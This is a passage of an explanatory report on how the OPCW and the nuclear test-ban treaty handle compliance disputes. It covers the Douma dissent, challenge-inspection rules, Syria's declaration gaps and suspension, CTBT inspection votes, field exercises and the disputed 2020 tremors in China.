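The inquiry investigated leaks and did not examine whether the chemist was right about the traces or Henderson about the concrete. In 2021 a group that included José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, asked the organisation to hear all the inspectors who had worked on the case, but the OPCW stood by its report.

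Another OPCW team re-examined the technical questions and concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The team commissioned new modelling and considered whether someone had staged the scene, but found no good evidence of staging. Its work makes Henderson's explanation much less likely, but it didn't persuade the critics, partly because the OPCW had again assessed its own case.

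Another laboratory could not have settled this argument, because nobody disputed the readings. The chemist accepted that the chlorinated compounds were present but questioned their source. To test his objection, the mission needed to compare the amounts with those in samples from similar houses that no gas had reached. Henderson's objection called for engineers to check each other's assumptions and calculations.

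It was harder to establish that a chemical weapon had been used in Douma than in Salisbury because of the substance involved. A Novichok has no ordinary reason to be on a door handle in an English city, so finding one there is almost proof of an attack. Chlorine is in bleach and tap water, so its traces are evidence of a weapon only when combined with the cylinders, the injuries and the witnesses' accounts.

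The OPCW could have dealt with the dissent more easily at the start. The annex lets inspectors attach differing observations to an ordinary inspection report, but the Fact-Finding Mission worked under separate terms, and its final report contained no dissent. If the report had included Henderson's assessment and the outside experts' replies, governments could have compared them in March 2019. Instead, they learned of the disagreement from a leak, which made an engineering dispute look like a cover-up.

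Medical workers from Douma denied that a chemical attack had taken place, and Russia brought some of the town's residents to The Hague to support that account. In January 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, the news agency AFP reported that three of the medical workers said Syrian officials had pressured them into giving false testimony.

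## How members demand clarification or an inspection at the OPCW

A laboratory can identify a chemical only if it has a sample, and a government hiding chemical weapons won't offer one. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) therefore lets any member demand an explanation from another member, and ultimately an inspection.

### Asking for an explanation

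The mildest step is to ask another government directly about something suspicious. That government has to reply within 10 days with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how the information resolves it. The two governments can also arrange a visit between themselves.

Instead of asking alone, a government can go through the Executive Council. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the suspected state has 10 days to answer, and the Council passes the answer back within another 24 hours. If the government finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may then call on the Director-General to appoint experts, who examine the available information and write a factual report. If the government is still unsatisfied, it can demand a special session of the Council, which both countries may attend even if neither has a seat.

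If the doubt remains 60 days after the request reached the Council, or if the matter is urgent, the government can ask for a special session of the Conference, where all 193 members can vote. At least a third of the members (65) must support the request. The Conference can then recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

The suspected government writes the answers in all of these steps, so it can meet every deadline with a simple denial. Article IX has no penalty for a poor answer. A written denial is still of some use to the government that asked, because later evidence may contradict it.

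### The challenge inspection

A member can also demand a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors visit a place the member has named on another member's territory. The place can be a factory or a military base, declared to the OPCW or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The accuser must describe the suspected violation and supply the information behind the suspicion. Nobody from either country can be on the inspection team, though the accuser may send an observer if the host agrees.

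Members disagree about whether an accuser must ask for an explanation before demanding an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that China, Iran and Russia have said it must, while the European Union has said it need not. The EU seems to be right, because Article IX says that members "should, whenever possible" consult first, "without prejudice" to their right to an inspection. An earlier draft used the stricter word "shall".

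The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its annex on verification, sets the timetable.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The host learns which site the inspectors will visit | At least 12 hours before they reach the point of entry, usually an airport |
| The host accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes another | 24 hours after they arrive in the country |
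| The host takes them to the boundary | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Talks about the boundary end | 72 hours after they reach the site |
| The host lets them inside | 108 hours after they arrive in the country |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to their office |
| The host receives a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |

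A host that uses all the time allowed has 12 + 108 = 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. Once at the site, the inspectors watch the exits and can search departing trucks, but not people or their private cars. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts went through an imaginary case hour by hour. They pointed out that staff could drive incriminating documents home. Until the inspectors reach the site, the host keeps its own log of the traffic, a procedure the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility".

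The host can't shrink the site, because the annex requires any alternative boundary to include the whole area that the accuser requested. Greengarden expected that Syria would have proposed a much narrower boundary, which the annex doesn't allow. But a host can enlarge the area, which gives it more places to hide things. If the two sides can't agree on a boundary, the host's boundary applies, but the inspectors keep their right to enter the area originally requested.

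Once the inspectors are inside, they and the host negotiate access to each room under rules called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to the substances on the treaty's lists. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. After trial inspections of its own facilities, the British government concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access.

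The secretariat told the workshop that inspectors could realistically collect and analyse about five to seven samples on site in 84 hours. The experts thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions but might find discrepancies that together pointed strongly to a violation.

### The vote to stop an inspection

The Executive Council does not have to approve a challenge inspection. It can only stop one, within 12 hours of receiving the request, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Stopping it takes three quarters of all 41 members. Three quarters of 41 is 30.75, so 31 members have to vote to stop, and any 11 can keep the inspection alive by not doing so. (The test-ban treaty has the opposite rule and requires a vote to approve.)

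The accuser and the accused may not take part in the Council's decision. If both have seats, 39 members can vote. Blocking the inspection takes 31 votes, or 79 per cent of those members, so it goes ahead if nine of them don't vote to block it. Tucker notes that excluding the two states works like two votes for the inspection. An abstention also works like a vote for it, as does an ambassador's failure to get instructions in time. The inspection also goes ahead if the Council fails to meet within 12 hours.

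The drafters evidently worried more about governments that would shield a violator than about malicious requests, which they dealt with mainly after the inspection. When the Council reviews the inspectors' final report, it considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the cost.

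### Why no member has requested one

*The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) reports that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and no request has become public since. Members have accused each other of violations without requesting one. In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical weapons, and Cuba has accused the United States of violations at the US base in Guantánamo Bay.

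One explanation is secrecy, since an accuser has to support its request with information. Tucker suggested that Washington may not have wanted to reveal how it got its information about Iran. This explanation fits Syria less well, because victims and rescuers there published thousands of videos.

Governments may also fear retaliation. Greengarden thought that several countries could reduce this risk by making a request together, and that the Council would probably stop a retaliatory request as frivolous. His second point is doubtful, because it takes 31 votes to block even a spiteful request. Only 29 members voted for the Council's July 2020 decision condemning Syria for using chemical weapons. If Syria had demanded an inspection of an American factory that week, those 29 votes would not have been enough to stop it, even if the United States had been allowed to vote. Managed access offers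 better protection, because a country with nothing to hide can cover its secrets and still show that it has no chemical weapons.

Fear that inspectors will find nothing probably matters more. The accused government can then say that the OPCW has cleared it, even if it used the five days to empty the building. Something similar happened at Barzah, a research centre outside Damascus that the OPCW inspected twice in 2017 under a separate Council decision. Syria delayed the first visit for four weeks, citing security, and the inspectors did not see every area. They reported no sign of a violation either time. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre anyway, in response to the attack on Douma. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead, but they had little reason to do so because they had already discounted two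 clean reports.

Many governments have had quieter options than a challenge inspection. In 2002 John Bolton, then the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, said that American officials had made "several visits" at other countries' invitation to resolve concerns, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. A member can also ask the secretariat to examine evidence on the member's own territory, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. Ukraine did so during its war with Russia, and in November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from near the front line contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a weapon of war. In Syria, a challenge inspection was less necessary because a Council decision of September 2013 already let any member name a suspicious site for inspection.

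Private visits cannot explain why nobody challenged a government that refused to cooperate. One reason is that no challenge inspection has ever been held. Bertha argues that the longer members wait, the more attention the first inspection will attract and the more people will expect of it. Several countries have held trial inspections, but by 2002 these had involved teams of only about ten people, whereas the workshop assumed that a large chemical complex would need 30.

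### The questions about Navalny

In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German scientists identified a Novichok nerve agent in samples taken after his transfer to Berlin, and OPCW laboratories confirmed that the poison belonged to that group. On 5 October 2021, 45 members used the first step of Article IX to ask Russia what it had done to investigate a chemical attack on its territory.

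Russia replied within days, well before the deadline. It denied responsibility and asked Britain, France, Germany and Sweden questions of its own. The countries that had asked did not accept this as an answer, but their only further step was to make statements at the OPCW.

A challenge inspection would have been hard to use here because the accusers would have had to name a site, and a laboratory that makes a few grams of poison is much easier to hide or move than a factory. Article IX works best for suspicions about a place, but the accusation against Russia was mainly about the people who had used the poison.

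### The gaps in Syria's declaration

When Syria joined the treaty in 2013, it had to declare all its chemical weapons and the places where it made and stored them. It gave up 1,300 tons of chemicals, according to The Century Foundation, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile. But OPCW staff doubted that the declaration was complete.

In April 2014 the Director-General set up a Declaration Assessment Team to work with the Syrian government on resolving the gaps in its declaration. The team interviewed officials, asked for documents, took samples and compared the results with the declaration. It eventually listed 26 issues. Syria said one facility had never produced chemical weapons, but the evidence indicated that nerve agents had been made there.

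Syria amended its declaration repeatedly, but ten years of talks resolved only seven of the 26 issues. The team depended on the government it was checking, and the talks stalled in 2021 after Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. Syria could still claim to be cooperating because it never completely broke off the talks.

### The power to name those responsible

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but it had no mandate to name the attacker. From 2015 a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations had that mandate, and it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. The UN Security Council had created the team with Russia's support, but Russia later vetoed its renewal, and its mandate ended in November 2017.

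Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Conference decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, so the proposal needed 71 of the 106 votes.

Russia argued that the treaty gave the OPCW no power to assign blame and that only the Security Council could do so. Supporters of letting the OPCW assign blame relied on the Conference's general power to take the measures needed to ensure compliance. Russia had a reasonable legal point, because the treaty doesn't mention assigning blame. But the treaty forbids members to use chemical weapons, and the OPCW can hardly enforce that ban against a member without saying whether that member used them.

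The secretariat formed an Investigation and Identification Team, which published its first report in April 2020. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. This was the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

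### The suspension of Syria's vote

On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved in the Ltamenah attacks, disclose its remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. Twenty-nine members voted in favour, three voted against (China, Iran and Russia) and nine abstained. Unlike the Conference, the Council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members (28 of 41) to decide matters of substance, so the decision passed with one vote to spare.

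Syria did none of the three things in time. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. Abstentions don't count at the Conference, so the decision needed only 68 votes. It would have failed under the Council's rule, which would have required two thirds of all 193 members, or 129 votes.

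Syria was the first member to lose its vote, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

### What the decisions oblige a state to do

The Council and the Conference have different powers under Articles VIII and XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Council can request that a state correct a violation by a set date. A request is weaker than an order, but the treaty already required Syria to do most of what the Council requested in 2020, including submitting a complete declaration. The Council can also inform all the members or recommend action to the Conference.

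If a state ignores the Council's request, the Conference can restrict or suspend the state's rights. This is either body's most effective power, because the OPCW can stop counting a state's vote without the state's cooperation. In grave cases the Conference can also recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions. In November 2023, for example, it recommended tighter controls on exports to Syria, but each government could decide whether to follow the recommendation.

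Neither the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties nor its Executive Council can use force or impose economic sanctions. The Conference can bring the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and the Executive Council can do so directly if the case is also urgent. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

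The Security Council had been involved in Syria's case since September 2013, when it adopted Resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to cooperate with the OPCW and warned of coercive measures if it did not. The OPCW still sends the Council monthly reports on Syria under that resolution, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But when Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. The Council could therefore carry out its threat only if Russia was willing to allow measures against an ally.

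### After the fall of Assad

The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 did more to resolve the dispute than ten years of talks and votes. The Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new authorities opened sites and archives to inspectors. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* describes what followed in detail. Its author, Abdulghany, writes for the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war.

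In May 2026 OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). On 15 June Syria added facilities, materials and munitions to its declaration. The finds showed that the OPCW's staff had been right to doubt the original declaration. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects about 100 more.

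On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other members co-sponsored it. Under the 2021 suspension, Syria was to regain these rights only after completing everything the Council had asked for in 2020. It hadn't, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open on 29 June. But in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to restore the rights in light of the progress made.

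That was a sensible way to treat a government that had inherited the weapons and was helping to find them. But it also meant members waived their own technical condition when they judged that the politics had changed.

By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs under OPCW verification, the first such destruction since 2014, according to *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026). The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, visited Damascus in October and praised Syria's cooperation again on 24 November, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026). Funding may now be a bigger obstacle than access. The OPCW estimates it needs an extra €12.3 million for this work in 2027, while the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy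 chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

### Bloc politics

Russia and its supporters say that voting has turned technical findings into bloc politics. Members had traditionally made most decisions by consensus, which they are supposed to seek under the treaty. If the Conference can't reach consensus, the chair must delay the vote for 24 hours while members keep talking. After June 2018, contested votes became common. That November, even the budget, which included money for the new investigators, went to a vote and passed by 99 to 27. Members also voted 82 to 30 against a Russian and Chinese proposal to review the investigators' mandate.

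The voting pattern partly supports the complaint. Western governments and their partners led the majority each time, and China, Iran and Russia led the opposition. Russia no longer has a seat on the Council, so it has even less reason to accept its decisions.

Supporters of the votes reply that under a consensus rule there would have been no finding. Syria or Russia could have blocked the investigators' mandate, as Russia had already ended the joint team's mandate in New York. Delegates voted on whether the secretariat should investigate, and later on what to do about its conclusion, but not on who had attacked Ltamenah. The investigators blamed Islamic State as well as Syria's government, concluding in 2024 that the group had used mustard gas in the town of Marea in 2015.

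The reply convincingly explains how the findings came about. The weapons found in 2026 also support the majority's judgement that Syria had kept part of its arsenal, though they don't prove who carried out each attack. But the votes did not persuade the outvoted governments. Syria rejected the investigators' authority until it had a new government, and Assad's government did not disclose the hidden weapons even after losing its right to vote.

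## How the test-ban treaty decides on an on-site inspection

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must vote for an on-site inspection before it can go ahead, whereas an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless members stop it. No government can ask for a CTBT vote until the treaty enters into force, but the procedure is already fully written. Most of it is in Article IV of the treaty, which FAS's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces.

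### From the request to the border

A government that suspects a nuclear explosion sends its request for an inspection to the Council and to the organisation's Director-General at the same time, and the deadlines for handling it start immediately.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The Director-General acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | The Director-General passes it to the accused state |
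| 24 hours | The Director-General sends it to the Council and all other members |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks | The accused state explains the event |
| 96 hours | The Council votes |
| 6 days | The inspectors reach the point of entry |
| 25 days after approval | The inspectors send the Council a progress report |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it |
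| 130 days after approval | The inspection ends even with the longest extension |

The Council may have little time to study the accused state's answer. If the Director-General asks for an explanation at hour 6, the answer is due at hour 78, 18 hours before the voting deadline. The inspectors may then have only 48 hours to reach the country, and the host must get at least 24 hours' notice before they arrive. The secretariat therefore starts packing as soon as it has a valid request, and stops if the vote fails.

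Inspections are urgent because aftershocks from an underground explosion die away and the radioactive gases that seep up through the rock decay. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so less than half is left after six days and less than 4 per cent after 25. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so about 60 per cent is left after 25 days and 8 per cent after 130.

According to Summers and Bramnik in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, CTBT inspectors get weeks because seismometers locate a small event only roughly, and the team may have to search up to 1,000 square kilometres, the treaty's limit. OPCW inspectors, by comparison, get 84 hours inside a site that the accuser has named.

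### What a government can use as evidence

A request for an inspection must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, technical information from a government's own satellites and sensors, or both. A defector's account does not qualify as evidence for a request. Governments must have collected their own information in a way that respects international law, including other states' sovereignty.

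*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) reports that some negotiators wanted to exclude national information, and others wanted separate treatment for requests that used it. The treaty allows it, without treating those requests separately. But a government may be unwilling to show such evidence in full, as the United States was over Russia's 9M729 missile, and other governments may not understand or trust what they see. This would be a bigger problem under the CTBT, because the accuser has to persuade about 30 governments in four days.

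The request must also give the results of any attempt to resolve the matter through talks, or explain why the requesting state made none.

### The vote to approve

Only votes in favour count towards the 30 needed. Abstaining, being absent or failing to instruct an ambassador has the same effect as voting against, so any 22 members can block an inspection by not supporting it. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected may speak but not vote. If both have seats, 49 members can vote, and 20 of them are enough to block.

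The distribution of seats makes 30 votes hard to reach. North America and Western Europe have ten seats between them. If the United States held one and made a request, it could get at most nine votes from its own region and would need 21 from elsewhere. Eastern Europe, the Middle East and South Asia, and the region from South-East Asia to the Pacific have 22 seats in total.

Suppose 20 members support an inspection, 10 oppose it and 21 are undecided. Under the CTBT's rule, the request fails. Under the OPCW's rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. If the CTBT had that rule, opponents would need 39 votes, so the inspection would go ahead. The undecided members decide the outcome in both cases, and they don't have to give a reason.

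The 30-vote requirement was a late compromise. The United States and its allies had wanted inspections to go ahead unless members voted to stop them. China, which worried that rivals would use inspections to spy, wanted approval to require a two-thirds vote, or 34 votes. In June 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority of 26. China objected, and in August the negotiators raised the number to 30, midway between 26 and 34.

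Other delegations shared China's caution. Chalmers and Wingo report that some wanted a technical or scientific group to assess the accused state's explanation before the Council considered a request, and that a few insisted on consultation before any inspection. Others feared that these steps would use up the days when the evidence was still fresh.

One advantage of requiring a vote to approve is that a host that turned inspectors away would be defying 30 governments that had just voted for the inspection, rather than a single accuser. The vote also gives more protection against malicious requests. We can't tell from experience whether it would produce fewer inspections than the OPCW's rule, since no OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection either.

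Governments that regret the compromise would find it hard to change. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the treaty's members and fails if any member votes against it. The treaty's easier procedure for technical changes does not cover the inspection rules.

### Votes during the inspection

Once the inspectors are in the country, the Council votes again at several points. The number of votes needed and the effect of an abstention are different from those in the earlier vote.

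| Question | Votes needed | If too few members vote that way |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection? | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Halt it after the progress report? | 26 to halt | It continues |
| Let the inspectors drill? | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend it by up to 70 days? | 26 to approve | It ends after 60 days |
| Reject the inspectors' advice to end it early? | 34 to reject | It ends |

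The Council has 72 hours for each vote except the decision to start the inspection. Twenty-two members can block an inspection at the start but are too few to halt it after the progress report, so a government that wants to shield a violator has its best chance in the first four days.

Drilling requires a separate vote because it is the most intrusive method inspectors can use, and perhaps the most conclusive. A drill that reaches the cavity left by an explosion can bring up radioactive debris that has no innocent explanation. Inspectors are supposed to begin with the least intrusive methods and use more intrusive ones only as needed.

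Continuing an inspection against the inspectors' advice requires a two-thirds vote, which protects the host. If the inspectors think they have learned all they can, the accuser needs 34 votes to keep them in the country.

The host can restrict access to sensitive places on much the same terms as at the OPCW. It never has to accept two inspections at once. The accuser may propose an observer. The host should normally accept the observer, and the inspection report records any refusal.

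### Inspectors report facts and governments judge them

The secretariat sends every member the network's raw and analysed data, but does not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. Chalmers and Wingo contrast this with the OPCW, whose secretariat must tell its Council about doubts over compliance, and with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors report non-compliance to their Director-General.

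Inspectors work under the same restriction. Their task is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, as far as possible, to gather facts that might help identify who was responsible. Their report covers what they found, how well the host cooperated and how much access they got. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations, whereas the OPCW's final report on Douma included none.

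The host has 48 hours to comment on the draft report. It can also identify information unrelated to the inspection and ask the secretariat not to circulate it. The Director-General must attach the host's comments and accept its proposed changes "wherever possible", but makes the final decision on the text. The report then goes to all members with any laboratory results.

The Council interprets the facts, and a finding against the host state would normally require 34 votes. As at the OPCW, the full conference can suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures, and the most serious cases can go to the United Nations.

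If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or halts an inspection for that reason, it can suspend the accuser's right to request another inspection or to serve on the Council. These penalties don't apply to an accuser that makes an honest case but gets only 29 votes.

A dispute over what the treaty bans would be harder to resolve. The treaty prohibits "any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define "nuclear explosion". The nuclear powers mostly understand it as a ban on any test that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, which they call the zero-yield standard. Two governments in dispute could take the question to the International Court of Justice, but only if both agreed to do so. The Council or the conference could also ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly allowed it.

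### Rehearsals in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

There have been no real inspections, so the best evidence of how well the inspectors would do comes from large field exercises. The CTBTO held the first in Kazakhstan in 2008 and the second in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014.

The Jordan exercise took four years to prepare and involved more than 200 experts, according to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). *LANL Team Joins Jordan Field Exercise to Evaluate CTBT Development Progress* (Dillon and Tabirian, 2015) reports that they came from 44 countries and searched for the site of a simulated explosion. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said it was now "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". John Walker, who led the evaluation, was more careful in a preliminary verdict that IPS quotes, calling the exercise successful "on its own terms"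 and clearly better than the one in Kazakhstan.

CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* announced a third exercise for 2025, but it did not take place that year. In November 2025 the CTBTO (2025) named Namibia as the new host, and its annual report for 2025 describes the Namibian exercise as the first since 2014.

The exercise in Namibia began on 10 October 2026 in the Erongo region, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reported that the inspectors set up their base in the coastal town of Swakopmund and searched about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted. The exercise was due to end on 20 November. No evaluation has appeared yet, but the CTBTO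 allowed a year to analyse the lessons from the exercise in Jordan.

Such exercises make the system look somewhat better than it is. The conference poster *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) points out that some artificiality is unavoidable, because organisers can take their time choosing a location. A real team would have six days to reach a place it had not chosen, in a country that might not want it there. Twelve years also separate the second and third exercises, so many of the people who learned from Jordan have probably moved on. Logistics also remain a concern. Research fellows who compared the first two exercises recommended improving logistics and the ways data are combined, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper on CTBTO Integrated Field*.

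No exercise can show how 51 governments would vote if one of them, or an ally, were accused. The closest substitutes are governments' past arguments over real tremors.

### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.3 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials suspected a test, partly because they had seen activity at the site, and the press soon reported their suspicion.

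Seismologists then located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. They also found that a smaller event, which looked like an aftershock, had occurred in roughly the same place four hours after the first. In November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had ruled out a nuclear explosion.

This was a reading dispute, and further analysis settled it without an inspection in Russia, but that took more than ten weeks. If the treaty had been in force and the United States had requested an inspection straight away, the Council would have had to vote after four days, before the mistaken account had been corrected. The 96-hour limit preserves physical evidence, but it can force the Council to vote before the seismic analysis is finished.

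### Western China, 2020

The tremors of 22 June 2020, which the United States blamed on a Chinese nuclear test, are much harder to explain because they were so small. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, made two statements about them in February 2026. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese policy institute JIIA, presents both statements together.

On 6 February, he said in a CTBTO statement (2026) that the network had detected no event that day consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He disclosed the two tremors only on 17 February, after journalists asked further questions. The statements are compatible, since a tremor can be too small to classify. But anyone who read only the first could easily have concluded that the CTBTO had cleared China.

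Floyd had also promised too much a few months earlier, in October 2025, when he said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). His own threshold of about 500 tonnes of TNT contradicts that. So does a more favourable estimate from the US National Academy of Sciences, cited by Chalmers and Wingo, that a country would have to stay below 100 tons to be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network.

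The American official Christopher Yeaw argued that the signal matched neither an earthquake nor mining and was almost certainly "a singular explosion", according to RBC-Ukraine. The CTBTO had counted two events. Newswav's *United States alleges 2020 Chinese nuclear test as Beijing rejects ‘unfounded’ claim* reports that Yeaw also suggested China had set off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, which specialists call decoupling.

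A rough calculation shows how much depends on the cavity. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use the formula

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes).

For the American magnitude of 2.75, this gives about 5 tonnes of TNT. Exploding the device in a large enough cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, which would raise the estimate to nearly 400 tonnes. Yeaw's colleague Thomas DiNanno had accused China of preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", according to NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*. The seismic data therefore fit the accusation only if the cavity muffled the explosion almost perfectly. They also fit a much smaller, unmuffled explosion, and they do not rule out a natural cause.

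ThePrint reports that China denied the accusation. The Kremlin's spokesman denied it on behalf of both China and Russia, according to torre.news' *US ramps up nuclear claims against China*. Daryl Kimball said in October that data from civilian seismic networks were also inconclusive (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a muffled nuclear test. Better methods may help with future disputed tremors, but they cannot add to the data the stations recorded in 2020.

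An inspection in the summer of 2020 might have settled the question, because even a muffled explosion produces radioactive gas. But the two locations that Floyd gave are about 59 kilometres apart, and a square of 1,000 square kilometres measures only 45 kilometres from corner to corner, so the accuser would probably have had to choose one. By the time the United States published its accusation, more than five years later, the xenon and argon had decayed to nothing. Inspectors sent now would have to find the right spot and drill.

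It is also doubtful that 30 governments would have voted for an inspection. Their evidence would have been two faint tremors that the secretariat could not classify, an American interpretation and a Chinese denial. Votes would be easier to get after an explosion well above 500 tonnes, but the network would probably have identified it already. An inspection therefore adds more when the signal is weaker, but the vote is also harder to win. The National Academy of Sciences conceded, in a passage that Chalmers and Wingo quote, that so much evidence might be required that the Council never calls an inspection.

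### Suspicions without a tremor

There is even less evidence for the Council to assess in the accusations against Russia. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. He did not cite a seismic event that others could examine, and Russia denied the charge. As Kimball notes, nobody has independently confirmed the US accusations against either country. President Trump has nevertheless threatened to resume US testing "on an equal basis".

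Experiments close to the standard can also go wrong by accident. Chalmers and Wingo mention a declassified American intelligence report that a Chinese experiment in 1993 had a "mishap" and went out of control. Members might well treat such a case more leniently than a deliberate test, though the treaty bans both.

The CTBTO's data are more persuasive against weak rumours. According to Rudaw, Floyd rejected social media claims that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

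### Proposals for talking first

A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can question it directly and must get an answer within 48 hours, compared with 10 days for OPCW members. It can also ask the Director-General for relevant information the secretariat holds. If it goes through the Council instead, the Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the other government has 48 hours to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply back. This takes up to 96 hours, which is also the time limit for a vote on an inspection, so the two processes can run at the same time. If the first answer is unsatisfactory and a second is no better, the government that asked can demand a Council meeting.

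Nobody has worked out how this would work in practice. Signatories began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002, but suspended the work a year later and have not resumed it. Chalmers and Wingo want them to agree on how the Council should direct such exchanges and what the secretariat should contribute. Members also need a shared idea of when a government has made the "every effort" to clarify a matter that the treaty calls for. Otherwise, the accused state can always say that the accuser should have tried harder.

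Chalmers and Wingo also suggest that governments first raise their doubts in private. Britain told the OPCW's members in 2003 that it had done this with several governments, and that some had corrected their declarations or invited British officials to visit a site. Formal questions are more public, and the accused government can use them to reach a wider audience. Russia, for instance, published confidential correspondence in its reply to the formal questions about Alexei Navalny.

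The most practical proposal is for the nuclear powers to declare what they do at their old test sites and let each other visit. Campaigners suggested confidence-building measures at these sites in 2005, but some governments called the idea premature. Kimball now wants the nuclear powers to start technical talks on it. Instruments near an experiment could detect a tiny chain reaction that a seismic station in the next country would miss. Visits could also begin before the treaty enters into force, and they wouldn't need the 30 votes that an on-site inspection requires. However, the host would decide which tunnels to show.

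New guidelines on consultation might also help the treaty gain ratifications it still needs, including those of India, Israel and Pakistan. During the negotiations, all three wanted consultation to be compulsory before the Council considered any inspection.

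## How WTO panels choose and use scientific experts

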